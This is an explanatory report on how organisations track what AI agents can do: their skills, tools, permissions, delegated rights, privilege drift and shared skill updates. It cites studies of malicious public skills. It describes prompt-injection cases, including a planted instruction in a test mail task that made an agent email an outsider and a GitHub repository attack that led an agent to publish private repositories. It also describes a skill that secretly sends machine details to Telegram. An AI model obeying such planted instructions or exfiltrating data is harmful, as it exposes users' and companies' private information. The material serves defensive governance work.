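# How organisations keep track of what their AI agents can do: skills, access and configuration across teams

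## What an AI agent is made of and who controls each part

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can look up or change a customer's record, send an email or start a payment. An organisation normally approves an agent for one business purpose, called its use case, but different teams keep changing the agent afterwards. For example, one team might connect it to a new system while another expands the access rights of an account it uses. To know what the agent can do, the organisation has to keep track of all its parts, which are held in different places and managed by different teams.

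Definitions of an AI agent vary somewhat. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus and lists common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the systems it covers by their architecture. Such a system takes in instructions, fetches more context from other resources as those instructions require, processes the results, may take an action and returns a response. The draft excludes language models that work only from their training data.

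### One pass through a task

A finance department might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an email arrives with an invoice attached, a program around the model, often called the harness, assembles the text the model will read: the standing instructions that describe the agent's job (the system prompt), the new task, and a list of available tools and skills. The model cannot access the company's systems directly. It produces text, some of which is a request for the harness to carry out.

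The model may first need instructions on how this company handles invoices. It can get them from a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task. The Agent Skills *Specification*, an open standard that began at the AI company Anthropic, defines a skill as a folder with at least one file of instructions. The agent loads the folder in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). It loads the full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when the model picks that skill for the task, and any further files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. The agent reads the main file, which refers to a second file about filling in forms, and opens that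 too before continuing with the user's request. The same folder holds a small program that extracts the fields from a form, which the agent can run without reading the code.

Next the model calls a tool, which is a function or connection that lets an agent read from or act on another system. The invoice agent might have one tool that searches purchase orders and another that queues payments. Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and using outside tools and data sources. Whoever runs a system sets up an MCP server for it, which lists the available tools and handles calls to them. The server usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, to determine what the caller may do.

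A call is a short message. For example, the sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July specification names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, "otters". When the harness calls a protected system, it also sends a credential, a key or token that identifies the account making the call, and the system checks that account's permissions. A permission is a right, held through an account or credential, to read or change something in a system. If the account has the necessary permission, the system carries out the call and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the model's text, and the model chooses its next step. Booth and colleagues note that an agent may repeat this loop many times, fetching more data each time, before it responds.

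### The configuration, part by part

An agent's configuration is all the parts and settings that determine its behaviour: model, instructions, skills, tools, permissions, memory and limits. Some platforms store much of this as a single object. *Define your agent*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, describes an agent as a versioned record of the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills. The version number starts at 1 and increases with every update that changes something. Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a similar saved object, as well as a quicker option where a developer supplies the settings when using the agent, without registering anything.

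Reading such a record for the invoice agent would not be enough to know what the agent can do. The record lists a connection to the payments system, but whether the agent's account can release a payment is set in the payments system itself or in the company's identity directory. The running agent can also differ from the stored one. Anthropic, for example, lets a developer override the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers or skills for one session without changing the stored agent.

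The table shows a typical arrangement for a large company. Job titles vary widely, and in a small firm one engineer may control every part.

| Part | What it does | Where it usually sits | Who can usually change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Interprets the task and picks each step | The AI supplier's service; the agent's settings name the version | The team that builds the agent; the supplier, when it updates or retires a model |
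| Instructions | Set the agent's role and rules | The agent platform or a code repository | The team that builds the agent |
| Skills | Add know-how and scripts for a kind of task | A repository, a shared library or a folder on someone's machine | The skill's author, and anyone who may install it |
| Tools | Connect the agent to other systems | A list in the agent's settings; the code behind each tool sits on a server elsewhere | The building team for the list; the team or supplier that runs the server for the code |
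| Permissions | Decide what a call may read or change | The identity directory and each connected system | Identity administrators, system administrators, and users who lend their own rights |
| Memory | Carries information from earlier work into later work | A database or files beside the agent | The agent as it works, its users, and the platform team |
| Limits | Block actions, cap them or require a person's approval | The harness, network gateways and connected systems | Platform and security teams |

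An instruction to an agent is easy to confuse with an enforced limit. The finance department could write into the system prompt that the agent must never queue a payment above €5,000. The model will probably comply, but the prompt can't block the tool call if the model misreads the rule or someone persuades it to make an exception. A cap in the payments system applies whatever the model does. IMDA therefore advises organisations to prefer access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over prompts that tell it not to. Someone still has to configure those controls. On Anthropic's platform, the ready-made set of tools, which lets an agent write code, read files and search the web, has the permission policy "always allow" until a developer changes it.

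Skills add no permissions of their own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of control in which the operating system limits what the agent's process can do, the harness determines which tools the agent has and how it gets authorisation to use them, and a skill works inside both. An installed skill runs with the files, network access and credentials that the session already has, but it can change what the agent does with them, which is why security researchers have begun to study skills in bulk.

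### Whose rights the agent uses

When the invoice agent calls the payments system, the system has to decide whose permissions apply. There are two basic answers.

An agent can have its own account. Microsoft, whose Entra directory manages accounts for many companies, calls this autonomous access. Administrators give rights directly to the agent's identity, and the agent can use them whether or not a person is present. This suits background work such as monitoring network logs or running scheduled maintenance. In Entra, each agent identity is created from a template called a "blueprint" and inherits limited permissions from it. The agent, its technical owner or its business sponsor can then request more. Settings on the blueprint, such as rules about when access is allowed, apply to every agent made from it, so an administrator can change them for all those agents at once.

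Alternatively, an agent can act for a signed-in person and use rights that this person already has. In Microsoft's version, the user controls which of those rights to delegate. A chat assistant that searches an employee's own files would normally work this way.

Whether an agent has its own account or borrows its user's rights changes what a reviewer would have to check. With its own account, the invoice agent can do the same things for everyone who uses it. A clerk who has no right to open suppliers' bank details might get them by asking the agent, unless something also checks the clerk's rights. Booth and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions, asking how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. With borrowed rights, the agent can do more for the finance director than for the clerk, and it can do more for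 the clerk as soon as the clerk is promoted, even though nobody has changed the agent. IMDA's rule of thumb for delegation is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

When an agent simply uses a person's credential, every later log shows the person instead of the agent, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells agent controls. Proper delegation avoids this by recording both the person and the agent. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity, and that the organisation record whether it acted independently or for a named user.

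In practice, an agent may use both arrangements. The invoice agent might read the shared inbox through its own account and queue payments under the clerk's. Microsoft also offers a user account that pairs one-to-one with an agent identity, for systems that require a mailbox or a calendar. Microsoft says teams "consistently fail to answer cleanly" the question of whether an agent is using its own identity, a user's delegated rights or some mixture. Standards bodies have not settled the question either. As of February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the industry how to handle authority in "on behalf of" scenarios.

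### Reach

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or trigger at a given moment, by any route. IMDA uses a similar term, "action-space", for the range of actions that an agent's tools and its permissions on those tools allow. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed. An agent that has full access to the payments system but follows a rigid script has a long reach and little autonomy.

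An agent's reach also includes what it can do indirectly, such as by handing work to another agent that has different rights. The hardest case may be the computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. IMDA notes that it can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing, without a purpose-built tool for each system. A list of its tools might have only one entry, which would give almost no information about its reach.

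To judge an agent's reach, a reviewer also has to consider its connections together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Suppose the invoice agent can read incoming email, edit supplier records and queue payments. A forged message about a supplier's "new bank account" could then result in a payment to a stranger, which none of the teams that granted those three permissions would have approved.

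### Who answers for the agent, and five questions to ask

The use-case owner is the person, usually in a business team, who answers for the agent's approved purpose and its results. For an invoice agent, this might be the head of accounts payable, who may have no login to most of the places in the table above. Microsoft's directory calls the nearest role a "sponsor", who has business accountability but no technical administrative access, and uses "owner" for a technical administrator. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity and makes owners optional. In Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little code, the sponsor on record is whoever created the agent, who need not be the person who answers for the business result.

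Larger organisations also commonly divide risk work into three lines: the people who run an activity and own its risks, the specialists who oversee those risks, and internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* define internal audit as the independent third line.

For all of these people, visibility comes down to whether the organisation can answer five questions:

1. Which agents exist?
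2. What can each one reach now?
3. What has changed since approval?
4. Who allowed each change?
5. Who can reverse it?

Oswal and Cadeddu have an overlapping list. They ask whether an agent exists, what it provably is, whether it may take a given action, what happened, and what the agent is made of and whether that has changed. Their third and fourth questions concern single actions, while the five above concern the agent's ongoing state, including things it could do but never has. For example, a log might show that the invoice agent has not released a payment all year, even though it has been allowed to since March.

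Answering each question also requires different records. For the first, a register of approved agents is not enough, because anyone who can call an API (an interface for programs) can create an agent, as Oswal and Cadeddu put it. The second requires current permissions from every connected system, plus the rights of any user whose authority the agent uses. The third requires a copy of what the organisation originally approved. A version history helps with the parts it covers.

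Finding out who approved a change is harder. The sample agent record in Anthropic's documentation has a version number and the times the agent was created and last updated, but no field for who made or approved a change. A company that keeps its agent definitions in a code repository can see who made a change from the repository's history, but the approver's name may exist only in a ticket or an email.

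Undoing changes to an agent can take several people. The team that built it can restore last month's system prompt, but only an administrator of the payments system can withdraw a right granted there, and the skill's author may work in another department. Even retiring an agent may not stop it immediately. When a developer archives an agent on Anthropic's platform, no new session can use it, but existing sessions continue to run.

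## How an agent's access and tools grow after approval

An agent's access can grow in at least five ways after approval: someone widens its role, someone connects a new tool, its users gain rights, a tool's publisher adds functions, or another agent takes on part of its work. Installing a skill also changes what an agent does, though mostly with access it already has. The people who make these changes work in different teams, and some work for other companies. Each kind of change is recorded in a different place, if at all.

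### A role that widens with the task

In July 2026, Microsoft described a common pattern. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use case seems to need only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft gives no figure for how often this happens.

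The team that builds the agent usually asks an identity administrator, or the administrator of the connected system, to make the change. The change should then appear in an audit log, but it may be hard to find there. Microsoft says Entra logs an agent identity's activity as "service principal" events, the category for accounts that programs use, and blueprint activity as application events. To reconstruct one agent's history, a reviewer has to know which of the company's many program accounts belongs to it. The reviewer also has to look in several places because, according to the security consultancy Compass Security (2026), an agent's permissions can be declared, inherited or assigned in four parts of Entra's identity model. Its tests found no restriction on which Azure cloud roles, including Owner, an agent could receive.

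An agent's access can grow even when no one names that agent, because agents inherit permissions from their blueprint. If an administrator grants the blueprint a new permission for an application marked as inheritable, Microsoft automatically passes it on to the blueprint's agents, though the administrator may have had only one of them in mind.

### A new tool connection

The team that builds an agent usually adds its tools, and one connection can add many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, and it can use them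 in every repository the user can access. An approver who sees only the request "connect the assistant to GitHub" could not tell from it how much access the assistant would get.

On platforms that version the agent's record, a new connection shows up as a new version. Microsoft logs what administrators, makers and users do in Copilot Studio and shows the logs in its Purview compliance portal. However, Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring vendor's research team, found that changes to certain agent settings did not produce the log events that Microsoft had documented. Microsoft may have closed these gaps since. A company can test such a log by changing a setting and checking whether the event appears.

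### Rights that come from users

An agent with delegated rights gains access whenever its user does. The person who changes the user's access may not know the agent exists. The user's access history records the change.

People also keep access rights from jobs they have left. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) describes a Société Générale employee who moved from monitoring trades to making them. He kept his old access rights, which helped him trade far beyond the bank's limits, and the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. An agent acting with his rights would also have had the access from both jobs.

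Sometimes an agent uses its access for more than was originally approved, even though nobody has changed its permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures built from incidents, describes grants that stay usable after the conditions for them have changed. In 28 of 44 such incidents, agents carried access or authority from earlier work into later activities that the user had not delegated. This may not appear in a permission log, since there is no new grant to record.

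### A tool whose own functions expand

A tool's publisher can expand what the tool can do without any action by the organisation that uses it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a case in Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update passed the usual test of software compatibility. But if a company had written its list of permitted commands for one shell, the list no longer determined what could run.

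Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 580 changes to existing tools that kept every old call valid, and 412 of these let the tool accept something new. Many were harmless, such as an extra filter or page number. Labelling by hand, they identified at least 76 that added or widened an argument that gives the caller real authority, such as choosing where data is sent. Most of these 76 came from a few servers, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are in general. The same releases also added 907 new tools.

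The survey covered eight software products that connect agents to these servers. Six did not ask the user to reapprove a widened tool, and the authors could not determine what the other two do. The code editor VS Code, for example, stores approvals under an identifier made from the tool's name, so an approval remains valid after any change that keeps the name.

When a tool changes after approval, the change is recorded in the publisher's release history. The organisation has its own record only if it saved the earlier definition. The public MCP registry would not help, as Kraishan (2026) found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records in *Same Name, Different Server*. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one such change "silently", with every identifier staying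 the same. Much of this was rewritten descriptions, so the percentages don't measure growth in access.

Saved definitions can also miss changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a repository that specifies only its name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. A routine rollback would therefore restore the public default. The paper also describes a Git server whose relevant definition was the same in two releases, and concludes that comparing definitions cannot detect changes in the code behind them.

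### Work passed to other agents

Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section can ask a second agent to update supplier records. Another team later lets the second agent create suppliers. The invoice agent may now be able to get a supplier created, although its own account and settings have not changed. The change appears only in the second agent's records.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to map these connections. Two agents are linked if one can write to a place the other reads, such as a ticket queue, or if they can communicate directly. Direct communication counts as a link in both directions, because an agent that receives a task sends back results, which can contain instructions. The map leaves out links below a chosen level of impact. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can influence through the remaining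 links, directly or through other agents. This deliberately overestimates an agent's reach, as Parisel does not claim that every link lets one agent command another. The map can also include agents that approve access for others, even if the approving agents have no sensitive data themselves.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that permissions narrow as work passes from agent to agent. This would block the request in the supplier example, provided the second agent's platform enforces the narrower permissions instead of running the request with its own.

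### Why access is easier to add than to remove

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it returns an error, work such as paying a supplier stops at once, and somebody calls the administrator. Extra permissions, however, cause no visible fault. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes the same imbalance among human users, who contact administrators when a system denies them access but rarely notice or complain when they have too much.

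The urgency also affects how much the administrator grants. Shen and colleagues cite a study of real cases in which 38.1% of fixes for denied access introduced a security misconfiguration. In one case, involving the web server Apache, the most popular answer on a forum was to switch off access control. Shen and colleagues also gave 20 people five real problems to solve, and 44.0% of the fixes were insecure without the researchers' diagnostic tool, compared with 2.0% with it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many such mistakes to trial and error. Administrators tried changes until the request went through, often because the error messages had too little information about what was wrong. This evidence concerns people using files and servers, but the same kind of administrator handles an agent's missing permission, under the same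 pressure.

Users who approve an agent's requests themselves seem to do no better. According to *Pincer* (2026), they rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline, and they look less carefully as the requests repeat. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

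Administrators have less incentive to remove access than to grant it. An agent may not have used a permission for months and still need it for the annual accounts. If an administrator removes it in March, the agent fails in December and the administrator gets the blame. Leaving it in place causes no immediate problem. Microsoft lists the typical results: teams grant a broad Owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never revisit it once the workflow runs, and temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. Access reviews are meant to counter this by periodically checking whether each permission is still needed.

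Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it does not stop permissions from building up. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step task: read a file, change a configuration, send a message. Each step needs one permission. If the agent gets all three at the start, it holds two unnecessary permissions at every step, a total of six. If it gets each one on demand and keeps it, it holds zero, then one, then two unnecessary permissions, a total of three. Either way, the agent finishes with all three permissions unless each one expires after its step.

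Yu and colleagues also ran a small test in which a language model handled a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent its one approved message, it encountered a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine attack runs where permissions persisted and in none of the three where they expired. The researchers had told the system in advance exactly what each step required, which a real organisation often won't know.

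The one-way pressure is weaker for tool updates because publishers also tighten their tools. In the sample Ameur and colleagues studied, 333 changes only narrowed what a tool would accept.

### An invented example: a bank's complaints agent

In an invented example, a bank approves an agent that sorts customer complaints and finds the policy that applies to each. It can read the complaint queue and the policy library but can't write anywhere. Over six months it gains three more permissions, each for a sensible reason.

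| Month | New permission | Reason given | Permissions held | Sources it can read | Places it can write or send | Routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Read the complaint queue and policy library | Sort complaints | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Read customer records | Check the account a complaint is about | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Write to the case system | Save staff from copying notes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
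| 6 | Send external email | Acknowledge complaints on time | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A route here is a pairing of a source the agent can read with an outlet where it can write or send. Three sources and two outlets give 3 × 2 = 6 routes. As permissions rise from 2 to 5, routes rise from 0 to 6. The last two grants add three routes each because each new outlet connects to all three sources.

The number of routes a grant adds depends on which grants came before it. Permission to read customer records added none in month 2, because the agent had no way to pass anything on. Two of the final six routes start with those records, so the same permission would have added two if the bank had granted it last.

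Some of these routes are harmless, such as copying a policy paragraph into a case note, but the route from customer records to external email could disclose someone's account details. The complaint queue makes this worse because outsiders write the text in it and could include instructions for the agent. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger of combining private data, untrusted content and external communication is "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". The complaints agent holds all three from month 6. Their proposal counts the power to change internal systems as an outlet, alongside external communication, so it would have blocked the case-system permission in month 4.

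Each approval was reasonable given what the approver knew. The owner of the customer records agreed to let an agent that couldn't send anything read them. The case-system administrator agreed to let it write some internal notes, and the mail team agreed to one more automated sender. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether an agent that reads strangers' messages and customer records should also send messages outside the organisation. Similarly, an administrator interviewed by Bauer and colleagues did not try to understand a file system's current state before changing it, because about ten of his peers could change it too. He only checked that the request fitted the university's fairly loose general policy.

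Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a similar invented example, which it credits to Ken Huang. A quarterly audit agent goes from three permissions to six in three months, ending with the right to send email. By the count used above, its routes rise from 2 to 8. The article then adds four more agents with similar histories, and by the third month all five can send email.

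### When wider access is the right decision

The bank may have wanted all of these changes. By month 6, its agent can check an account, record the result and answer the customer, which is more useful than sorting a queue.

Holding an agent to its first permissions also causes problems. Parkinson and colleagues discuss a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who must approve each extension separately will approve broad increases just to make progress. They propose that an agent start with a small baseline and receive extra access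 for limited periods. If the agent has a legitimate and lasting need for more access, the owner can approve a larger baseline.

Growth becomes drift when the running configuration differs from the approved one and nobody has approved the difference as a whole. A bank that assessed the complaints agent in month 6 might well keep all five permissions, but it could limit the email tool to sending a fixed acknowledgement to the address on the customer's file. There would still be six routes, but the one from customer records to the outside world could carry almost no data.

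## How installed and shared skills change what an agent can do

A skill can change what an agent does while its tools and permissions stay the same. Suppose an invoice agent can already read incoming email and edit supplier records. Someone then installs a skill with the instruction "when a supplier writes about a new bank account, update the record". The agent will probably start doing so, but a reviewer who compared its permissions before and after would find no difference.

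### What is in a skill folder

The main file in a skill folder, SKILL.md, begins with a short header. The Agent Skills specification requires only a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters in the header, but the author may add a licence, a note on technical requirements and a list of pre-approved tools. The instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other files, such as templates or data.

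An agent loads a skill in stages, starting with the name and description, so a skill can affect an agent that never opens it. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, warns that an agent can choose a new skill over an existing one if the new skill's description is too broad. Tests can also miss a skill's extra files, which the agent opens last and only for some tasks. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's settings. Their test runs never triggered the script because no other file in those skills mentions it.

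An agent may get skills from several places. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, in the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, lists a folder managed by the company, the user's personal folder, the project's code repository, plugins and the user's online account. If skills in the first three places share a name, the company's version takes precedence, followed by the personal one and then the project's. A developer with a personal skill called "deploy" will therefore run that instead of the project's version, while colleagues without one run the project's.

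Agents can also write skills. Once Claude Code has worked out how to build and test an application, it can use a built-in skill to save the steps as a new skill in the project. Later sessions and other agents then follow those steps.

### The same permissions put to new uses

A skill adds no permissions of its own. Installing it gives it, in Pandey and colleagues' words, "the standing to direct the agent, not new privilege". For example, an agent may have had permission to send email for a year without using it, until a new skill makes sending email a routine step.

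*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" from a public marketplace. The skill claims to record a user's working sessions on their own computer and chart them. To show last week's chart, the agent only needs to read the local records. But the skill also tells it to collect identifying details of the computer, network settings and the history of typed commands, and to send material to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram.

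Skills usually bring no new access, but there are exceptions. If an author leaves a password or key in a skill's files, the agent can use any account it opens. Anthropic's guide tells reviewers to look for these. In Claude Code, a skill folder can also be a plugin with its own MCP servers, which give the agent more tools. A skill's list of pre-approved tools can remove a step where a person would have confirmed an action.

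### What three studies of public skills measured

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Agent Skills in the Wild*), Wu and colleagues, and Pandey and colleagues have each scanned public skills in bulk, looking for different things. In the table, precision is the share of flagged skills that really have the fault, and recall is the share of faulty skills that the scanner flags.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counts | Result | Checks on accuracy |
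| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132, collected in December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns in the instructions or code | 26.1% had at least one | Precision 86.7% and recall 82.5% on 200 skills labelled by hand |
| Wu and colleagues | 68,312 | Actions that the user's task did not authorise or did not need | 6,590 skills, or 9.6% | Precision 94.06% and recall 95.00% on 200 skills labelled by hand |
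| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, scanned in July and August 2026 | Capabilities that the files show evidence of | 70% had at least one "elevated" capability | No precision figure |

Liu and colleagues used two automatic scanners to find suspicious skills and an AI model to judge each one. About half of the 26.1% of skills they flagged, or 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity patterns, such as relying on a software package without specifying its exact version. Another 5.2% of the total had a high-severity pattern, such as hidden instructions or code that harvests credentials. The researchers reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in only 23.

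Correcting for the scanner's errors barely changes the overall figure of 26.1%, because false alarms and missed faults almost cancel out. The scanner caught 82.5% of faulty skills and passed 94.2% of clean ones, which gives a corrected rate of (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) ÷ (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 26.5%. Liu and colleagues put the true rate at 23–30% after allowing for other uncertainty, such as the AI model giving different results between runs.

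Wu and colleagues tested skills against particular tasks. Their system maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out any that don't fit its stated purpose. It then writes user requests that would trigger those actions, and runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as published and once without the suspect action. The action counts as a fault if an AI model judges that the request didn't authorise it or that the task still succeeds without it.

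In 5,092 of the 6,590 faulty skills, the fault was only in the written instructions, so checking the scripts alone would have missed most of them. The precision figure may overstate how accurate the system's flags are in the wild, because half of the labelled skills were faulty, compared with about a tenth of those in the wild. With a larger proportion of clean skills to misjudge, false alarms could make up more of the flags. A later check of 300 skills flagged in the wild is better evidence, and it found that about 94% of the flags were correct.

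In the study by Pandey and colleagues, an AI model read each skill's files and listed the capabilities the skill could use. Half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands, which go directly to the computer's operating system. 31% showed evidence of sending data over a network, and 13% of reading credentials. These capabilities are not faults in themselves, and many are legitimate, since a skill that tests software, for example, has to run commands.

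The scanner also flagged 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious. Among the skills with high or critical exposure, meaning those whose capabilities reached furthest, four in five were not flagged. The researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had labelled benign and found no missed threats. But several of the researchers work for the company that owns the scanner, and when they rescanned 89 skills, it gave the same verdict only 84% of the time.

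The three studies might treat the same skill differently, such as one that backs up a folder to cloud storage using a key stored on the user's computer. Liu and colleagues' scanner might flag it for reading the key or for sending data out. Wu and colleagues would pass it if the user had asked for a backup, but not if it also copied the browser history. Pandey and colleagues would list its capabilities: reading files, reading credentials and using the network. Because the studies measure different things, their rates of 26%, 10% and 70% can't be read as a trend.

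All three samples came from public marketplaces, so none of them provides an estimate for the skills inside a company, and Liu and colleagues caution that theirs may not represent enterprise use. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a library of 87 internal skills at Yahoo, but the accompanying survey asked 67 engineers about their working experience, not about security. Internal skills are probably less likely to be deliberately malicious, since colleagues write them and can be identified. But they are more likely to direct agents with access to customer records or payments, where an honest mistake could do more damage.

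### How one edit reaches many agents

When several agents load the same skill, an edit to it can change all of them at once. According to Anthropic's guide, agents that developers run through its API use the latest version of each skill unless the developer fixes a version number. Anyone in the shared workspace who uploads a new version therefore immediately changes the production agents that load that skill without a fixed version. The service has no usage statistics for skills, so a company using it has to keep its own log of which agents use which skill. Without that log, a skill's author might not know whom to warn about a change.

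Assistants for staff have different rules. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, an administrator can give a skill to everyone, and employees can publish skills to a company library or share them with chosen colleagues. Sharing with colleagues requires no approval. Recipients must switch the skill on, and then they automatically get each new version the next time they use it.

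The company can require a review of skills published to the library. The reviewer sees every file and what has changed since the last version. Once the reviewer approves an update, all users of the skill receive it. The company can instead choose an "open" setting, which lets employees publish without review. Even where the company requires review, administrators' own submissions skip it, although Anthropic's enterprise guide recommends that authors never review their own skills.

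The audit log for these assistants records who shared a skill and with whom, but not its contents, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere to find out what the skill told the assistant to do. These are one supplier's rules, and other platforms may handle updates differently.

### An invented example: one skill, five agents

In an invented example, a company's accounts payable team maintains a skill for summarising a supplier's record, and five agents load the latest version of that skill. The team wants its invoice agent to catch missing bank details, so the team adds two instructions to the skill: include the supplier's bank details in the summary and, if there are none, email the supplier to ask for them.

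| Agent | Can read bank details | Can email suppliers | Likely effect of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice agent | Yes | Yes | Finds missing details and asks for them, as intended |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | No | Copies bank details into purchase requests that many employees can read |
| Supplier helpdesk agent | Yes | Yes | May include bank details in its replies to outsiders |
| Contract agent | No | Yes | Treats all bank details as missing and emails every supplier it deals with |
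| Reporting agent | No | No | Leaves a gap in its reports or returns an error |

The contract agent causes trouble because it has less access. It can't see suppliers' bank details, so it treats them as missing. The suppliers then receive unexpected emails asking for those details, and the emails look a lot like fraud.

Nobody changed any of the agents' permissions, and the teams that run the other four agents did nothing. If an agent's record lists the skill without a fixed version, the record would look the same as before. These teams would probably hear about the edit from a confused supplier or employee.

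Reviewing the edit might not have helped. Both instructions are reasonable for the invoice agent, the one the author had in mind. To predict the other effects, the reviewer would have needed to know which agents load the skill and what each can read and send. This affects whether a company should govern whole agents or components such as skills, which the next section discusses.

### Proposed remedies and what they miss

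One proposal is for each skill to declare the permissions it needs. Liu and colleagues show a sample skill with a "permissions" field, but the current specification has no such field. The closest equivalent is "allowed-tools", an optional list of pre-approved tools that is marked as experimental. Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified" soon after it was published.

The "allowed-tools" field lists tools that an agent can use without asking. If an author lists all commands of the version-control program Git, an agent that supports the field can run them without asking, including those that publish code. The name is misleading, because the agent can still use unlisted tools, though it may have to ask first.

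Few authors use the list, and fewer use it accurately. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 pre-approved any tools. They compared each of these lists with the skill's files:

- 59% left out something that the skill could do.
- 39% included something that it didn't need, which may remove a useful confirmation step.
- 22% matched.

Skill authors have no standard way to declare that a skill reads credentials. Even an accurate list of a skill's capabilities is little help if the skill runs shell commands, since these can do almost anything the session allows. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could instead work out a skill's capabilities from its files and attach the result to the version examined, but they have not built such a system.

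Fixed versions would have prevented the problem in the five-agent example, because each team could have tested the new version before adopting it. Anthropic recommends fixed versions for production agents, along with a full security review of every update. It also suggests computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any file does, to confirm that the agent is running the reviewed version.

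However, fixing a skill's version doesn't fix the versions of the outside software it relies on. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared such dependencies, and 99% of them had at least one without a fixed version. An unchanged skill can also have new effects when the agent's permissions grow. If an administrator later lets the reporting agent email suppliers, it could start sending the same requests as the contract agent. Fixed versions also slow repairs, because five teams, rather than one, have to adopt a security patch.

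Companies can also scan skills before publication. Anthropic offers its larger customers a scan that looks for signs of malice, such as hidden code, data transfers to an outside service and instructions that tamper with safeguards. The scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through the API or those a company already had when it turned scanning on. The edited supplier skill would probably pass, because its author meant no harm and its instructions look ordinary.

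Scanners also give different results for the same skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two scanners on software-engineering skills from the marketplace ClawHub. It found that 48.3% of the skills were marked as suspicious by at least one scanner, but only 19.6% by both. This is partly because the scanners check for different problems. One mostly caught risky commands and downloads, while the other more often caught overly broad instructions and unclear limits on access.

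Scanning skills one at a time can miss risks that come from combining them. For example, an attacker could write a skill whose misleading output causes a second, harmless skill to do something dangerous. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such chains. It works out which resources each skill uses and how, then checks which skills could pass risky data or instructions to each other. Among 2,500 skills from ClawHub, all the high-risk ones were connected to each other through such links. The links show what could happen if an agent used the skills together, not observed attacks.

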